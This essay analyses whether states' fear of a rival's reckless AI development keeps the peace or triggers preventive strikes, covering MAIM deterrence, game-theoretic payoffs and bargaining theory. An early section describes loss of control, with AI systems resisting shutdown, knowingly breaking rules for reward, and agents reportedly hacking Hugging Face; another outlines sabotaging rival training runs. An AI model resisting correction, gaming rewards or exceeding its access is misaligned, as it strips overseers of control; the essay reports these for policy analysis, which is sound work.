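# Fear of Reckless Rival AI Development as a Trigger for Preventive Strikes

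## Why might shared fear of losing control of AI keep the peace?

Fear of reckless rival AI development is the worry that another state is building advanced AI so carelessly that its project endangers everyone. Some writers on international security expect this fear to restrain states, since no government wants to build a machine that destroys its own country. Others argue that it could give a government a reason to attack a rival's data centres before the rival finishes the system. The most dangerous systems do not exist yet, so much of the debate relies on models, analogies with nuclear weapons and guesses about how governments would reason.

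Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that it might be as far above humans as humans are above frogs. The paper cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, which gave a 50% chance that AI could outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. Estimated dates have since moved much earlier, and a few researchers think AGI is already here. They disagree partly about what counts as AGI. Models in 2024 could solve complex physics problems but still miscount the letters in "strawberry", so there may be no clear date when AGI arrives. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) suggests that governments instead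 watch for specific abilities, such as carrying out AI research with no human involved.

They call this kind of research an intelligence recursion because each generation of AI designs the next. Suppose a developer has one AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed, and runs 10,000 copies of it. Even if this made progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would fit into a year, and a country that started a few months ahead could end up years ahead. Rendall and colleagues note the sceptics' reply that brilliant ideas still have to get through procurement and production. It is unclear how quickly a lead in research would make a country more powerful than its rivals.

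Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its developers' wishes and they cannot correct or stop it. In the usual account, the problem starts in training. Developers reward a system for doing what they want, but many different goals would produce the same rewarded behaviour, and the developers cannot easily see which one the system has acquired. It may therefore behave quite differently in use. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without interruption, so the system could have a reason to stop people from switching it off even if its goals involved no hostility to them. Rendall and colleagues see early signs in current systems that knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward, and cite the investigations of a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. A full loss of control would be a similar incident that nobody could stop.

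Nobody knows how likely that is. In the same 2023 survey, 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Hendrycks and colleagues think losing control is the default outcome of a recursion run at full speed. Katzke and Futerman (2024) decline to give a likelihood in *The Manhattan Trap*.

### Fear of dominance and fear of catastrophe

A government can fear dominance, meaning that a rival's project succeeds and gives the rival a lead in power so large that other states can no longer resist its demands. Nuclear weapons currently stand in the way, since even a much weaker country can threaten to retaliate. A superintelligence might remove that obstacle by finding the other side's submarines and mobile launchers, or by designing a missile defence that lets nothing through, although the political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues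 cite, thinks that countermeasures could defeat such schemes. A government can also fear catastrophe, meaning that the project fails because its developers lose control, and the resulting system harms their own country and everyone else's.

For a government that fears a rival's AI project, the rival losing control of the AI may be about as bad as the rival using it to dominate. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, points out that a superintelligence that escaped American control could disempower both the United States and China, so for China it would be no better than American dominance. But fear of dominance depends on who owns the project, and a country may be relaxed about a close ally's lead. Fear of catastrophe extends to allies' projects too. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, expect that even allies would be gravely concerned if a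 state began a recursion.

Good safety engineering eases the fear of catastrophe, but it can make the fear of dominance worse, because a superintelligence that reliably obeys its owner is a better weapon. A rival's progress on safety ought to reassure a government that says it fears catastrophe, but it may not reassure one that fears dominance.

### Prevention, preemption and deterrence

A preventive strike is an attack meant to remove a danger that the attacker expects to grow, when no attack from the other side is imminent. A preemptive strike is made in the belief that the other side is about to attack. Bombing a data centre because of what its AI system might become in two years would be preventive.

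Writers on AI use "preventive" and "preemptive" loosely. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang write of "preventive sabotage" in their paper and of "preemptive sabotage" in their short version of it for Time, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*. The difference matters because "preemptive" implies that the other side is about to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that seeking dominance through superintelligence can count as an act of war, which would make sabotage self-defence, though a government whose project was sabotaged would probably disagree.

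Hendrycks and Khoja define deterrence as shaping how others perceive risk to influence what they do. The familiar example is mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other would retaliate with devastating force.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, proposed a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. States would deter rivals from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage their AI projects. At least at the lower levels of escalation, the sabotage would not target rivals' cities or armies.

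The sabotage would target what Hendrycks and colleagues call destabilizing projects, meaning attempts at a monopoly on superintelligence. Their clearest example is a recursion, in which AI systems develop better AI on their own. They want ordinary commercial AI services left alone, and they hope the threat of sabotage will give states leverage to demand inspections, so that states don't have to rely on spies to distinguish those services from attempts to gain world power.

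The methods form an escalation ladder. A state begins with espionage, such as reading the messages of a company's engineers. It can then turn to covert sabotage, in which insiders tamper with training data or hackers degrade a training run so that the finished model performs poorly. Training is unpredictable enough that the developer might blame bad luck. The next steps are open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or the power plants that supply it, then physical attacks on the buildings. The last step is wider hostilities, including threats to assets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues include physical attacks on the ladder but think they are probably unnecessary.

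Delaney separates a prediction from a recommendation, which readers of the proposal tend to confuse. The prediction is that a state bidding for an AI monopoly should expect sabotage, whether or not anyone has agreed to a doctrine, because large data centres are easy to find and hard to protect. Burying one could make construction take three to five times as long as normal and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. The recommendation is that governments accept this situation and make it safer. Hendrycks and colleagues want them to agree on what each step of the escalation ladder means, build data centres far from cities and refrain from fortifying them, much as the superpowers limited missile defences in 1972. They intend the standoff to be temporary. If all went well, it would end with AI slowly improving itself under the supervision of several states, with the benefits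 shared.

Critics doubt that sabotage would work or that states would dare to try it, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) add in *Against racing to AGI* that MAIM can deter only if the key people already believe in it. Even if MAIM does work, it differs from nuclear deterrence in that a state acts on its opinion of a rival's project, rather than in response to a missile launch that everybody can recognise. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a developer can expect sabotage "if *any* rival believes it poses an unacceptable risk".

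Either fear is grounds for that belief. A rival endangers other states if it loses control of its AI, and also if it keeps control of a sufficiently powerful system. This makes the case for sabotage robust, since a government need not decide which outcome is more likely before it acts. An attack under MAIM would therefore not by itself show whether the attacker feared a catastrophe or merely wanted to stop a competitor from getting ahead. The precedents the paper mentions in passing, Bertrand Russell's advocacy of preventive strikes on the Soviet Union and American plans against the Chinese bomb, leave room for the same doubt.

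### The argument that fear produces restraint

MAIM relies on threats. A more hopeful line of thought holds that states would need few threats, or none, if they understood what they were building. It goes roughly like this:

1. An AI system that escaped its developers' control would endanger their own country as well as everyone else's.
2. Governments care above all about the survival of their states.
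3. So no government gains by building such a system carelessly.
4. Governments that understand this will hold back from dangerous projects, and will welcome restraint in others.
5. If all of them hold back, nobody has a dangerous project for anyone else to attack.

Katzke and Futerman give the fullest version of this argument. They start from the assumption that makes a race attractive, which is that superintelligence would overwhelm any army. If that is true, a superintelligence outside its maker's control would overwhelm the maker's army too. Progress would also have to be extremely fast for one country to pull so far ahead, which would leave little time to develop methods of control. A government should therefore grow more afraid of trying to build superintelligence as it becomes more convinced of the military advantage it would bring.

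They conclude that the situation is a trust dilemma, a game in which each side prefers joint restraint to anything else but would rather race than be the only one to hold back. In their illustration each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and the state it leaves behind gets 0. (Their printed table fits this description only if one reads the column player's payoff first. Read in the usual order, it would make restraint the best choice whatever the other side did, and there would be no dilemma.)

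With these payoffs, the argument needs little trust. Let *p* be the probability that the other side holds back. Restraint is then worth 10*p* on average, and racing 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Restraint is better whenever *p* is above one ninth, about 11%. Katzke and Futerman therefore think that inspections could be far from perfect and still suffice, and that a treaty would probably not need military enforcement. Hendrycks and colleagues, however, expect states to break any treaty not backed by the threat of force.

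This result depends, however, on the value of 2 assigned to racing alone. Katzke and Futerman set it that low because they expect racing alone to bring a risk of war and a dangerous concentration of power at home, as well as a risk of losing control. Suppose instead that only the risk of losing control mattered, and that sole possession of a controlled superintelligence were worth 20 on the same scale and an uncontrolled one nothing. (These figures are invented for illustration.) A government that puts its own chance of losing control at 90% expects 2 from racing alone, and it will gladly hold back if others do. One that puts the chance at 40% expects 12, which is more than the 10 it would get from joint restraint, so it will race whatever the other side does. One government's greater confidence in its own engineers is enough to turn the trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma.

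Even a government that takes the danger seriously may still build superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman describe a United States that sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If Washington considers Chinese dominance as bad as a loss of control, it will build. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* calls this predicament the "suicide region", in which both governments know that the technology is unsafe but fear the other's success more. There is still a case for restraint, though a weaker one. *The Selfish Moratorium*, from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, reports a game-theoretic analysis in which a moratorium serves a state's own interest under certain conditions, but leaves open whether those conditions hold today. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* likewise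 presents mutual restraint as an alternative to threatening preventive war.

Governments show some signs of sharing the fear, at least in words. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, the American side wanted the talks to cover the testing of advanced models and a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents. When Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen that November, Xi called for the two countries to keep AI under human control, and the US Treasury secretary said the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions (Rediff, 2026, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*). But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the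 agreement appeared in no written statement, and that Trump used the same trip to reject any rules that would "control or stifle" the technology. An agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions also doesn't limit what laboratories may build.

Step 4 of the argument depends on two premises that are not obvious. The first is that states agree on which projects are dangerous. Rendall and colleagues expect even people trying to act responsibly to disagree about what is safe, and experts' disagreement about loss of control gives little reason to doubt them. The second is that each government fears its own project as well as its rival's. A government might instead believe that only its own laboratories are careful. If it put the chance of disaster at 40% for its own project and 90% for its rival's, it would see good reason to continue and even stronger reason to make its rival stop.

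When a government in that position sees a rival continue a project it considers reckless, will fear restrain it or lead it to attack? If it attacks, how could outsiders tell whether it is trying to prevent a catastrophe or fighting for dominance?

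## How can fear of a shared catastrophe lead one state to attack another?

A government that considers a rival's project reckless can accept the danger or try to end it by force. Suppose at first that it fears only a catastrophe, and doesn't mind what the rival would do with a system that worked. Let *p* be its estimate of the probability that the project ends in catastrophe, and *L* its own loss if that happens. If it does nothing, its expected loss is *p* × *L*.

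A strike would probably remove only part of this risk, since the rival might rebuild, or might have a second site that the attacker missed. Let *r* be the share of the risk that a strike removes, and *W* the expected cost of striking, retaliation included. After a strike the government expects to lose (1 − *r*) × *p* × *L* to a catastrophe, plus *W*. Attacking looks better than waiting when

*r* × *p* × *L* > *W*

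Nobody can reliably measure *p*, and *r* and *W* depend on military details that governments keep secret. Still, an attacker can meet the condition without being hostile to the rival or expecting to gain anything from the war. The rival may be well-meaning, or even an ally.

### Adding the fear of dominance

Real governments would probably fear dominance as well. Let *q* be the probability that the project succeeds and gives the rival dominance, and *H* the loss from living under it. If a strike removes the same share of both risks, the condition becomes

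*r* × (*p* × *L* + *q* × *H*) > *W*

The two motives add up, and together they can justify an attack that neither would justify alone. In an invented example, *r* is 0.5 and *W* is 10. A 10% chance of losing 100 to a catastrophe contributes 5 to the left-hand side, and a 20% chance of losing 60 to dominance contributes 6. Neither exceeds *W* alone, but their sum, 11, does. The attacker could truthfully say that it would not have attacked without the fear of catastrophe, and a critic could say just as truthfully that it would not have attacked without the fear of dominance.

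A government this close to the threshold might respond to modest reassurance. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which looks at how the United States could make preventive war less likely, suggests that making adversaries more confident that America would not trample them might be enough. In the example, lowering the chance of dominance from 20% to 15% brings the total down to 9.5 and prevents the attack. But reassurance about intentions does not lower *p*, the attacker's estimate of the chance of catastrophe. If *p* were 30%, that fear alone would contribute 15, and no promise of good behaviour after success would prevent the attack.

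The probabilities also depend on each other, because a rival that loses control of its system cannot use it to dominate anyone. Suppose a government is sure that a rival who kept control of a superintelligence would dominate it, and considers dominance just as bad as a catastrophe. It then expects to lose *L* whether or not the rival keeps control, so *p* does not affect its decision. Such a government would have the same reason to attack a careful project as a careless one, so even a sincere belief that the rival was reckless would not be why it attacked.

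Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about a race to superintelligence in which trailing states regularly ended up in direct military conflict. They quote the explanation that, without a treaty protecting other states' autonomy, those states could see the leader's deployment as an existential threat. That sounds more like fear of dominance than fear of an accident. The players also don't suffer the retaliation, so they may set *W* too low.

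### The same fear with different estimates

This example, which also uses invented figures, again leaves out dominance to isolate the effect of fear of catastrophe. Two states would each lose 100 in a catastrophe. A strike would halve the risk, but the attacker would lose 10 by striking. The rival gains 5 by continuing its project.

If both states put *p* at 0.30, the rival expects to lose 30 to gain 5, so it stops without being threatened, as in the hopeful argument. If the rival instead trusts its own engineers and puts *p* at 0.02, it expects to lose only 2, so it continues. The attacker still puts *p* at 0.30, and a strike would cut its expected loss from 30 to 15. That reduction is greater than the 10 it would lose by striking, so it attacks.

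Both governments fear the same catastrophe, which would hurt them equally, and they differ only in how likely they think it is. A small difference would not lead to an attack, because the rival stops development once its own estimate passes 0.05 and the attacker holds off until its estimate passes 0.20. An attack therefore requires the attacker to think the catastrophe is at least four times as likely as the rival does. AI researchers disagree so widely about loss of control that a gap of that size between two governments is plausible.

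The danger may remain even if both governments understand how bad a catastrophe would be. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) treats the cost of losing control as the key variable in whether a moratorium serves a state's own interest, and finds signs that governments increasingly see this cost as high. Here is what happens in the example when both governments raise *L* together but keep their separate estimates of *p*.

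| Loss in a catastrophe | Rival's expected loss from continuing | What a strike saves the attacker | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 7.5 | Rival continues, no attack |
| 100 | 2 | 15 | Rival continues, attack |
| 200 | 4 | 30 | Rival continues, attack |
| 300 | 6 | 45 | Rival stops |

In this example, the attacker strikes once *L* passes about 67, but the rival, which is the more confident government, does not stop until *L* passes 250, nearly four times as much. Between those values, growing alarm about the consequences only strengthens the case for attacking. Alarm brings peace when it is great enough to make the rival stop. Complacency can also keep the peace. Rendall and colleagues expect that leaders with no experience of superintelligence may dismiss it as science fiction, which would make preventive war less likely but a loss of control more likely.

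### Why wouldn't they make a deal?

The attack in the example is wasteful. The rival estimates that it gains a net 3 from continuing (5 minus 2), so it would stop for any payment above 3. The attacker expects to lose 25 if it strikes (10 from the strike and 15 from the remaining risk), so it would pay up to 25 to stop the project if stopping removed the danger completely. Any payment between 3 and 25 would then leave both sides better off than an attack. The payment could be money, advanced chips or an end to sanctions.

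Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why rational governments fight wars. Wars always destroy something, so these governments should be able to find a settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. He illustrates this with two people who must divide $100. Either can start a fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is then worth $30 to each, so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30.

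One explanation is that states fight when they cannot divide what they are disputing. Fearon finds this unconvincing because states can usually offer something else in compensation. In 1898, for example, President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. An AI project is easier to compromise over than most disputed thrones, since a government can slow the project down or open it to inspectors without abandoning it.

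*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows that if both sides know everything relevant and fighting is costly, a government content with the status quo should always prefer buying off its opponent to fighting, however large the concession. It need only offer what the opponent could expect to get from a war. The opponent is then no worse off, and the government keeps everything the war would have destroyed. The two main explanations for why deals fail are therefore that governments hide what they know and that they cannot commit themselves to keeping a deal.

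#### Private information

Governments know things about their own strength and willingness to fight that others don't, and they have reasons to lie about them. Suppose the attacker expects to lose 30 without a deal or a strike, and a strike would reduce that loss by 15. The rival believes a strike would cost the attacker 20, which would make it worse than doing nothing, so the rival asks for 28. But the strike would really cost 10, bringing the attacker's total loss to 25, so it refuses to pay and bombs the data centres. It could have told the rival its true cost, but the rival would have had little reason to believe it, because a government facing a cost of 20 would have said the same thing to get a better price.

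MAIM depends on avoiding this mistake. Hendrycks and colleagues deny advocating attacks on other countries' AI facilities, and compare their work to Cold War analysis of mutual assured destruction, which did not advocate nuclear war. In the example, the rival continues only because it thinks the attacker is bluffing. The threat of sabotage would work if the rival believed it. A strike that halved both the rival's gain and its risk would leave it with at most 1.5, so if the strike also did more than 1.5 of damage, the rival would rather stop with nothing in return than be attacked.

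Private information could also explain why the two governments put *p* at 0.30 and 0.02. Fearon, following the economist John Harsanyi, holds that two fully rational people with the same evidence should reach the same estimate. On this view, the rival must have evidence that the attacker lacks, such as the results of its safety tests. The rival could share those results, but this might not convince the attacker, because a careless developer would also share reassuring results and might withhold alarming ones. The rival may also worry that sharing them would reveal its methods.

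Fearon also mentions that analysts with the same facts can disagree because the world is complicated. He finds this entirely plausible but does not count it as a fully rational explanation of war. For AI, it may well be the more important source of disagreement. Researchers who have read the same papers disagree about loss of control, so two governments could exchange every test result they have and still disagree widely about it.

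They can make a deal without agreeing about *p*. The range from 3 to 25 exists even though one side's estimate is fifteen times the other's. Disagreement about who would win a war, by contrast, can rule out a deal. In Fearon's example, if both people were certain of winning, each would value the fight at $80, and no division of $100 could satisfy both. Disagreement about the danger of an AI project creates the dispute, but something else has to prevent a settlement.

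#### Promises that nobody can check

Suppose the two states agree on a payment of 10. The rival has 10 if it takes the money and stops, but it expects to have 13 if it secretly continues. Nothing in the deal removes this temptation. If the rival continues, the attacker has paid 10 and still expects to lose 30 to a catastrophe, for a total of 40. It would have done better to strike at the start and lose 25.

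The attacker should pay 10 for the deal only if it thinks the rival is more likely than not to keep its word. At even odds, it expects to lose the payment of 10 and another 15 from the remaining risk, the same total of 25 that it expects to lose without the deal. This is far more trust than the one-in-nine chance that is enough in Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma, because here the attacker has an alternative it considers tolerable.

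Paying in instalments while inspectors watch the data centres would help, since a rival that cheated would lose the later payments. But inspections cost money and may have to continue for decades. In the example, a deal saves the two sides 22 together, so inspections that cost more than that would cancel the benefit. Powell describes a similar route to war, in which a state attacks because deterring its opponent forever would cost more than trying to remove the threat.

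Instalments also work only while the rival needs them. Powell finds that large, rapid shifts in power make deals collapse, because the side that becomes stronger no longer has a reason to honour them. Fearon makes the same point about preventive war. A rising state should be willing to make concessions to avoid an attack while it is weak, but it cannot guarantee that it will keep to them once it is strong. An intelligence recursion could produce such a shift within months. A rival that secretly completed one would have little need for the next instalment and little reason to fear the penalty for cheating.

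The rival also has reason to distrust the deal, because the other side may stop compensating it or demand more once it has dismantled its project. Powell describes a similar problem in bargaining over Czechoslovakia before the Second World War and over the Golan Heights in 1967, where giving up territory would have weakened a state in the next negotiation. A government that believes AI will decide the balance of power would expect giving up its project to weaken it in the same way.

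A compromise that lets the rival continue its project under a promise of greater care is also weak because the rival could make the promise honestly and still break it. Its engineers may not know how to keep control of a superintelligence, so the other government would have to judge their competence as well as their leaders' good faith. Engineers do know how to switch the machines off, so a promise to do that would not raise the same doubt.

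Better information won't always keep the peace, either. In Powell's example, British leaders in the 1930s were at first unsure what Hitler wanted, and they made concessions. As they learned more, they became convinced that they could not accept what would satisfy him. Inspectors might similarly confirm that a rival's AI project was as careless as feared. If the rival still refused to change course, the government that sent the inspectors would have lost its best reason to wait.

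### When each side thinks the other is reckless

Now suppose both states have projects, and each puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.02 for its own and 0.30 for the other's. If both continue, each expects a net gain of 3 from its own project and a loss of 30 from the other's, for a total of −27. If both stop, each gets 0. By its own estimate, each state would therefore be 27 better off if both stopped, and neither would have to pay the other.

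The two states may still continue their projects, because each gains 3 by continuing, whatever the other does. They are in a prisoner's dilemma even though neither wants dominance.

Both sides also meet the condition for a strike, since each would avoid a loss of 15 by accepting a loss of 10. If striking first could weaken the other side's ability to hit back, each would also have to worry about when the other would attack. A government that was willing to wait another year might then strike tonight because it expected an attack tomorrow. Its motive would have changed from preventive to preemptive. Powell traces both kinds of war to the same inability to make binding promises.

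Most formal models of the AI race leave out this kind of disagreement. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a paper for the research organisation RAND, models two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that neglects safety. The country that gets to AGI first receives *A* and the other receives a smaller amount *B*. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance of winning falls from one half to *x*. If either accelerates, both suffer a shared loss *c*, which covers loss of control, misuse and war between great powers.

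A country that accelerates alone therefore gains (0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) and loses *c*. If the gain is larger than *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma and both accelerate. If *c* is larger, they are in a coordination game, in which neither wants to accelerate as long as the other stays cautious. With invented values of 100 for *A*, 20 for *B* and 0.25 for *x*, the gain is 20, so mutual caution is stable if *c* is 30 but not if it is 5.

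This supports the view that fear brings restraint, but it assumes, as Abraham and colleagues state, that both countries perceive the same risks. Suppose one country puts *c* at 5 and the other at 30. The confident country accelerates. The worried one now suffers *c* whatever it does, so it too gains 20 by accelerating. It joins a race it considers disastrous because the model includes no way to stop the other side.

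Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, builds a whole theory on this effect. Two states compete for a prize worth *V*. Developing the system costs *I*, and with probability *π* it stays under control. If one state deploys it and the winner takes everything, the payoffs, with *L* for the cost of catastrophe, are:

- for the state that deploys, *πV* − (1 − *π*)*L* − *I*
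- for the state that waits, −(1 − *π*)*L*

The catastrophe appears in both lines, so it cancels out when a state compares them, and the state deploys whenever *V* exceeds *I*/*π*. With *π* at 0.5, *I* at 10 and *L* at 100, the threshold is a prize of 20. A state with no competitor would wait until the prize was worth 120. Tan calls the range between these two values the suicide region, the term the Lowy Institute's article uses. A worse catastrophe widens this region but does not slow the competing states.

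In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, a state that holds its fire survives, so a more terrible war gives it a stronger reason to hold back. A state that holds back in the AI race can still die of its rival's mistake. This is the sense in which waiting is worthless in Tan's model. (The "preemption" in the title means deploying an AI system first. It does not mean attacking anyone.)

The conclusion is too strong as a general claim about waiting. A state gains nothing by waiting because Tan assumes that the other deploys at that moment anyway, with the same chance of failure. If both waited another year, safety research would have time to raise *π*, as it does elsewhere in the model. Tan's result therefore applies to the end of a race, when a rival is about to deploy, and less well to the years before.

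Tan does not include the option to attack the rival, but adding it changes the result. A strike reduces the chance that the rival's system ruins everyone, so the catastrophe no longer cancels out. In a race that has reached this stage, a larger *L* strongly increases a state's incentive to attack without changing its incentive to deploy first.

Tan considers states that think themselves safer than their rivals, and uses the term "saviour premium" for their extra reason to deploy first. The premium equals *L* multiplied by the difference between the state's values of *π* for its rival and for itself. If a state puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.02 for itself and 0.30 for its rival, and *L* is 100, the premium is 28. Tan finds similar reasoning among the leaders of AI companies, who have justified joining the race by saying that others would be less careful. A government that reasons this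 way believes it can save the world by winning the race or by attacking its competitor, and the most frightened government has the strongest reason to do either.

A minor disaster might not bring the two sides together. Tan predicts that it would not slow the race, because the winner would still take everything. Its effect on the risk of an attack would depend on which government became more worried. In the worked example, the rival would stop if an accident in its own laboratory raised its estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 0.02 to 0.06. But if the rival dismissed the accident as a fluke while the other government raised its estimate from 0.15 to 0.30, the accident would start a war.

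### The comparison with geoengineering

Like AI, solar geoengineering has side effects that cross borders. It would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space. One country could do it alone, and every other country would have to live with the new climate. In *Contesting the Climate*, Bas and Mahajan (2020) model a world in which states can use this technology, reverse its effects with countergeoengineering, or use military force to stop others from changing the temperature. They find that countries that want different temperatures can waste a great deal of effort pushing the climate in opposite directions.

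A state can pursue geoengineering, like AI, without intending any harm to the state that wants to stop it. *Geoengineering and the Use of Force* imagines India preparing to launch a geoengineering scheme after diplomacy has failed. Many would then argue for a surgical strike on the launch facilities because time had run out. India could reply that its purpose was peaceful and that it too was acting out of precaution. The developers of a superintelligence could say the same if they believed their system would prevent some other disaster.

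How much a state would lose by attacking matters in both cases. *Stopping Solar Geoengineering Through Technical Means* (2018) describes the view that sanctions or military threats might deter a small state, but that little might stop a determined great power. In the terms used here, *W* depends heavily on whose project it is. A government might bomb a small country's data centre over a risk that it would tolerate from China or the United States.

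But disputes over solar geoengineering and AI have different causes. Countries that want different temperatures will still want them even if they agree on all the science. Two governments that both fear losing control of AI want to avoid the same outcome, so evidence could in principle resolve their dispute. That should make the AI dispute easier to settle, but the risk of waiting makes it harder. Solar geoengineering lowers temperatures only temporarily, and a state that dislikes the result can try to counteract it. A state that waits to see whether a superintelligence escapes control may have no second chance, so it has more reason to act early on an uncertain estimate.

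### Wouldn't fear of nuclear war prevent the attack?

A government that takes catastrophe seriously should also fear nuclear war, and the states closest to building superintelligence have nuclear weapons. This is probably the best reason to expect restraint. It works mainly through *W*, which is the direct loss from the strike plus the chance of nuclear war multiplied by the loss from such a war.

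Suppose the direct cost in the worked example is 2, and that nuclear war would be exactly as bad as an AI catastrophe, with a loss of 100. A total cost of 10 then implies an 8% chance of nuclear war. Since the strike reduces the expected loss from an AI catastrophe by 15, the attacker would accept up to a 13% chance of nuclear war. More generally, if the two disasters are equally bad and the direct cost is negligible, a strike makes sense when it lowers the probability of an AI catastrophe by more than it raises the probability of nuclear war. A state that fears nuclear war may therefore still attack, but only if it expects the strike to work and its estimate of *p* is high.

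The answer also depends on whether the two disasters are equally bad. Many people would survive most nuclear wars, but a hostile superintelligence might kill everyone. A government that considered nuclear war only half as bad would accept a 26% chance of it in the example. One that considered extinction incomparably worse than nuclear war could justify almost any war. A sincere fear of catastrophe might therefore be more dangerous than ambition, because a state that only wants to get ahead has less to gain from risking a nuclear exchange and still has much to lose.

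Nuclear danger may also lower *r*. A rival that survived the first attack might rebuild hurriedly, underground and with fewer precautions. If this made a catastrophe more likely than before, *r* would be negative, and no estimate of *p* could justify the strike. For the rival, continuing now carries a risk of nuclear war on top of the 2 it expects to lose from an accident. That might persuade it to stop, or it might carry on because it concludes that the other side is too frightened to attack.

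Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either superpower going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and that a state might do so again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, especially if an intelligence explosion were visibly under way. Their comparison concerns a shift in power, so it supports the dominance term more than the catastrophe term. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) consider the probability of such a war low in absolute terms.

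Deterring an attack does not remove the fear behind it. If *W* rose from 10 to 20 in the worked example, the attacker would stay at peace but still expect to lose 30. It would then have strong reason to look for an option less harmful to itself than an open strike, such as sabotage that the rival might mistake for bad luck.

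## How would a state judge that a rival's AI project is reckless?

The attacker in the worked example put the chance of a catastrophe at 30%, while the rival put it at 2%. A real government would need a basis for its estimate. A reckless project is one whose developers impose a serious risk of catastrophe on others without reasonable precautions, so the government would need evidence that the system is dangerous and that the developers are careless. Foreign observers can learn a fair amount about a project's size, but it is much harder for them to learn how careful its developers are.

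### What can outsiders see?

Satellites can photograph data centres, and analysts can estimate a site's electricity use from its cooling equipment and power supply. They can also use sales figures to roughly estimate how many advanced chips a country has, though smuggling makes the count less reliable. Developers publish safety reports on many of their models. Once a model is public, a foreign government can also test it, especially if the developer releases the weights, as Chinese developers often do. Weights are the numbers that make up the trained model, and releasing them lets anyone run a copy. However, the US Commerce Department had published only three assessments of Chinese models by June 2026, with delays of weeks or months, according to *Red Lines*, a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) (Remler, 2026).

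A state cannot see a rival's training methods, internal test results or unreleased models. These matter most because an intelligence recursion would happen inside the company, possibly months before the public saw any resulting product.

| What observers can see | What it helps them estimate | What they still don't know |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres and power use | How much computing a project could use | What the machines are doing |
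| Chip purchases | How fast a project could grow | Whether the chips will train new models or serve customers |
| Published safety reports | Which risks the developer claims to have tested | Which results the developer left out |
| Released models | How the public version behaves | How stronger internal versions behave |
| Incidents | Where a precaution failed | How many other failures stayed secret |

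The first two rows show only a project's size. Two developers could run the same chips in identical buildings, one with strict limits on what its AI agents may do and the other with none, and the satellite photographs would look the same. The other rows relate to how careful a developer is, but the developer controls much of what appears in them. Size is also an unreliable guide to danger. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI the way people count planes or missiles, and they consider current assessments of AI capabilities imprecise and frequently wrong.

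### Would spying fill the gap?

MAIM depends on governments noticing a dangerous project in time to sabotage it. Jason Ross Arnold's commentary *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that they may well fail. Chips and data centres are poor guides to progress because a better algorithm can make up for a shortage of both. Arnold cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model of January 2025 cost considerably less to develop than leading American models and surprised senior US policymakers. Progress could also come in a burst too short for spies to report and leaders to respond. The work is also scattered, with at least a dozen American laboratories developing advanced models, some of them at several sites.

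A state could misjudge its rival in two ways. In Arnold's example of a false positive, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that China is pulling ahead, when it is only preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. A false negative would be failing to notice a new model design that gave China superintelligence first. Arnold expects a frightened government to consider the false negative worse, since it might be able to manage retaliation for a mistaken attack but not permanent domination by its rival. This would strengthen the pressure to strike first.

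Arnold writes about judging how close a rival is to superintelligence. A government judging recklessness would face the same difficulties and would also have to learn what precautions the rival was taking.

The usual reply is that spies can find out what satellites cannot. Hendrycks and colleagues expect cyber espionage against AI projects to be relatively easy, and Arnold lends this some support by calling security at Western laboratories "shockingly lax". A spy who could read a company's internal messages might learn the results of its safety tests, its plans for the next training run and whether managers had overruled engineers who wanted to delay that run. These details would fill in much of the right-hand column of the table.

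It would do so unevenly, however. Arnold thinks that Chinese laboratories are probably much harder to infiltrate than American ones, although the models they release openly give the United States some information. Beijing may therefore know much more about American precautions than Washington knows about Chinese ones. Spying can also increase suspicion, because the same stolen files would help a government to monitor a rival's project or to copy it, and the victim may assume that the aim is to copy. The victim might also plant false information to make its project look less advanced.

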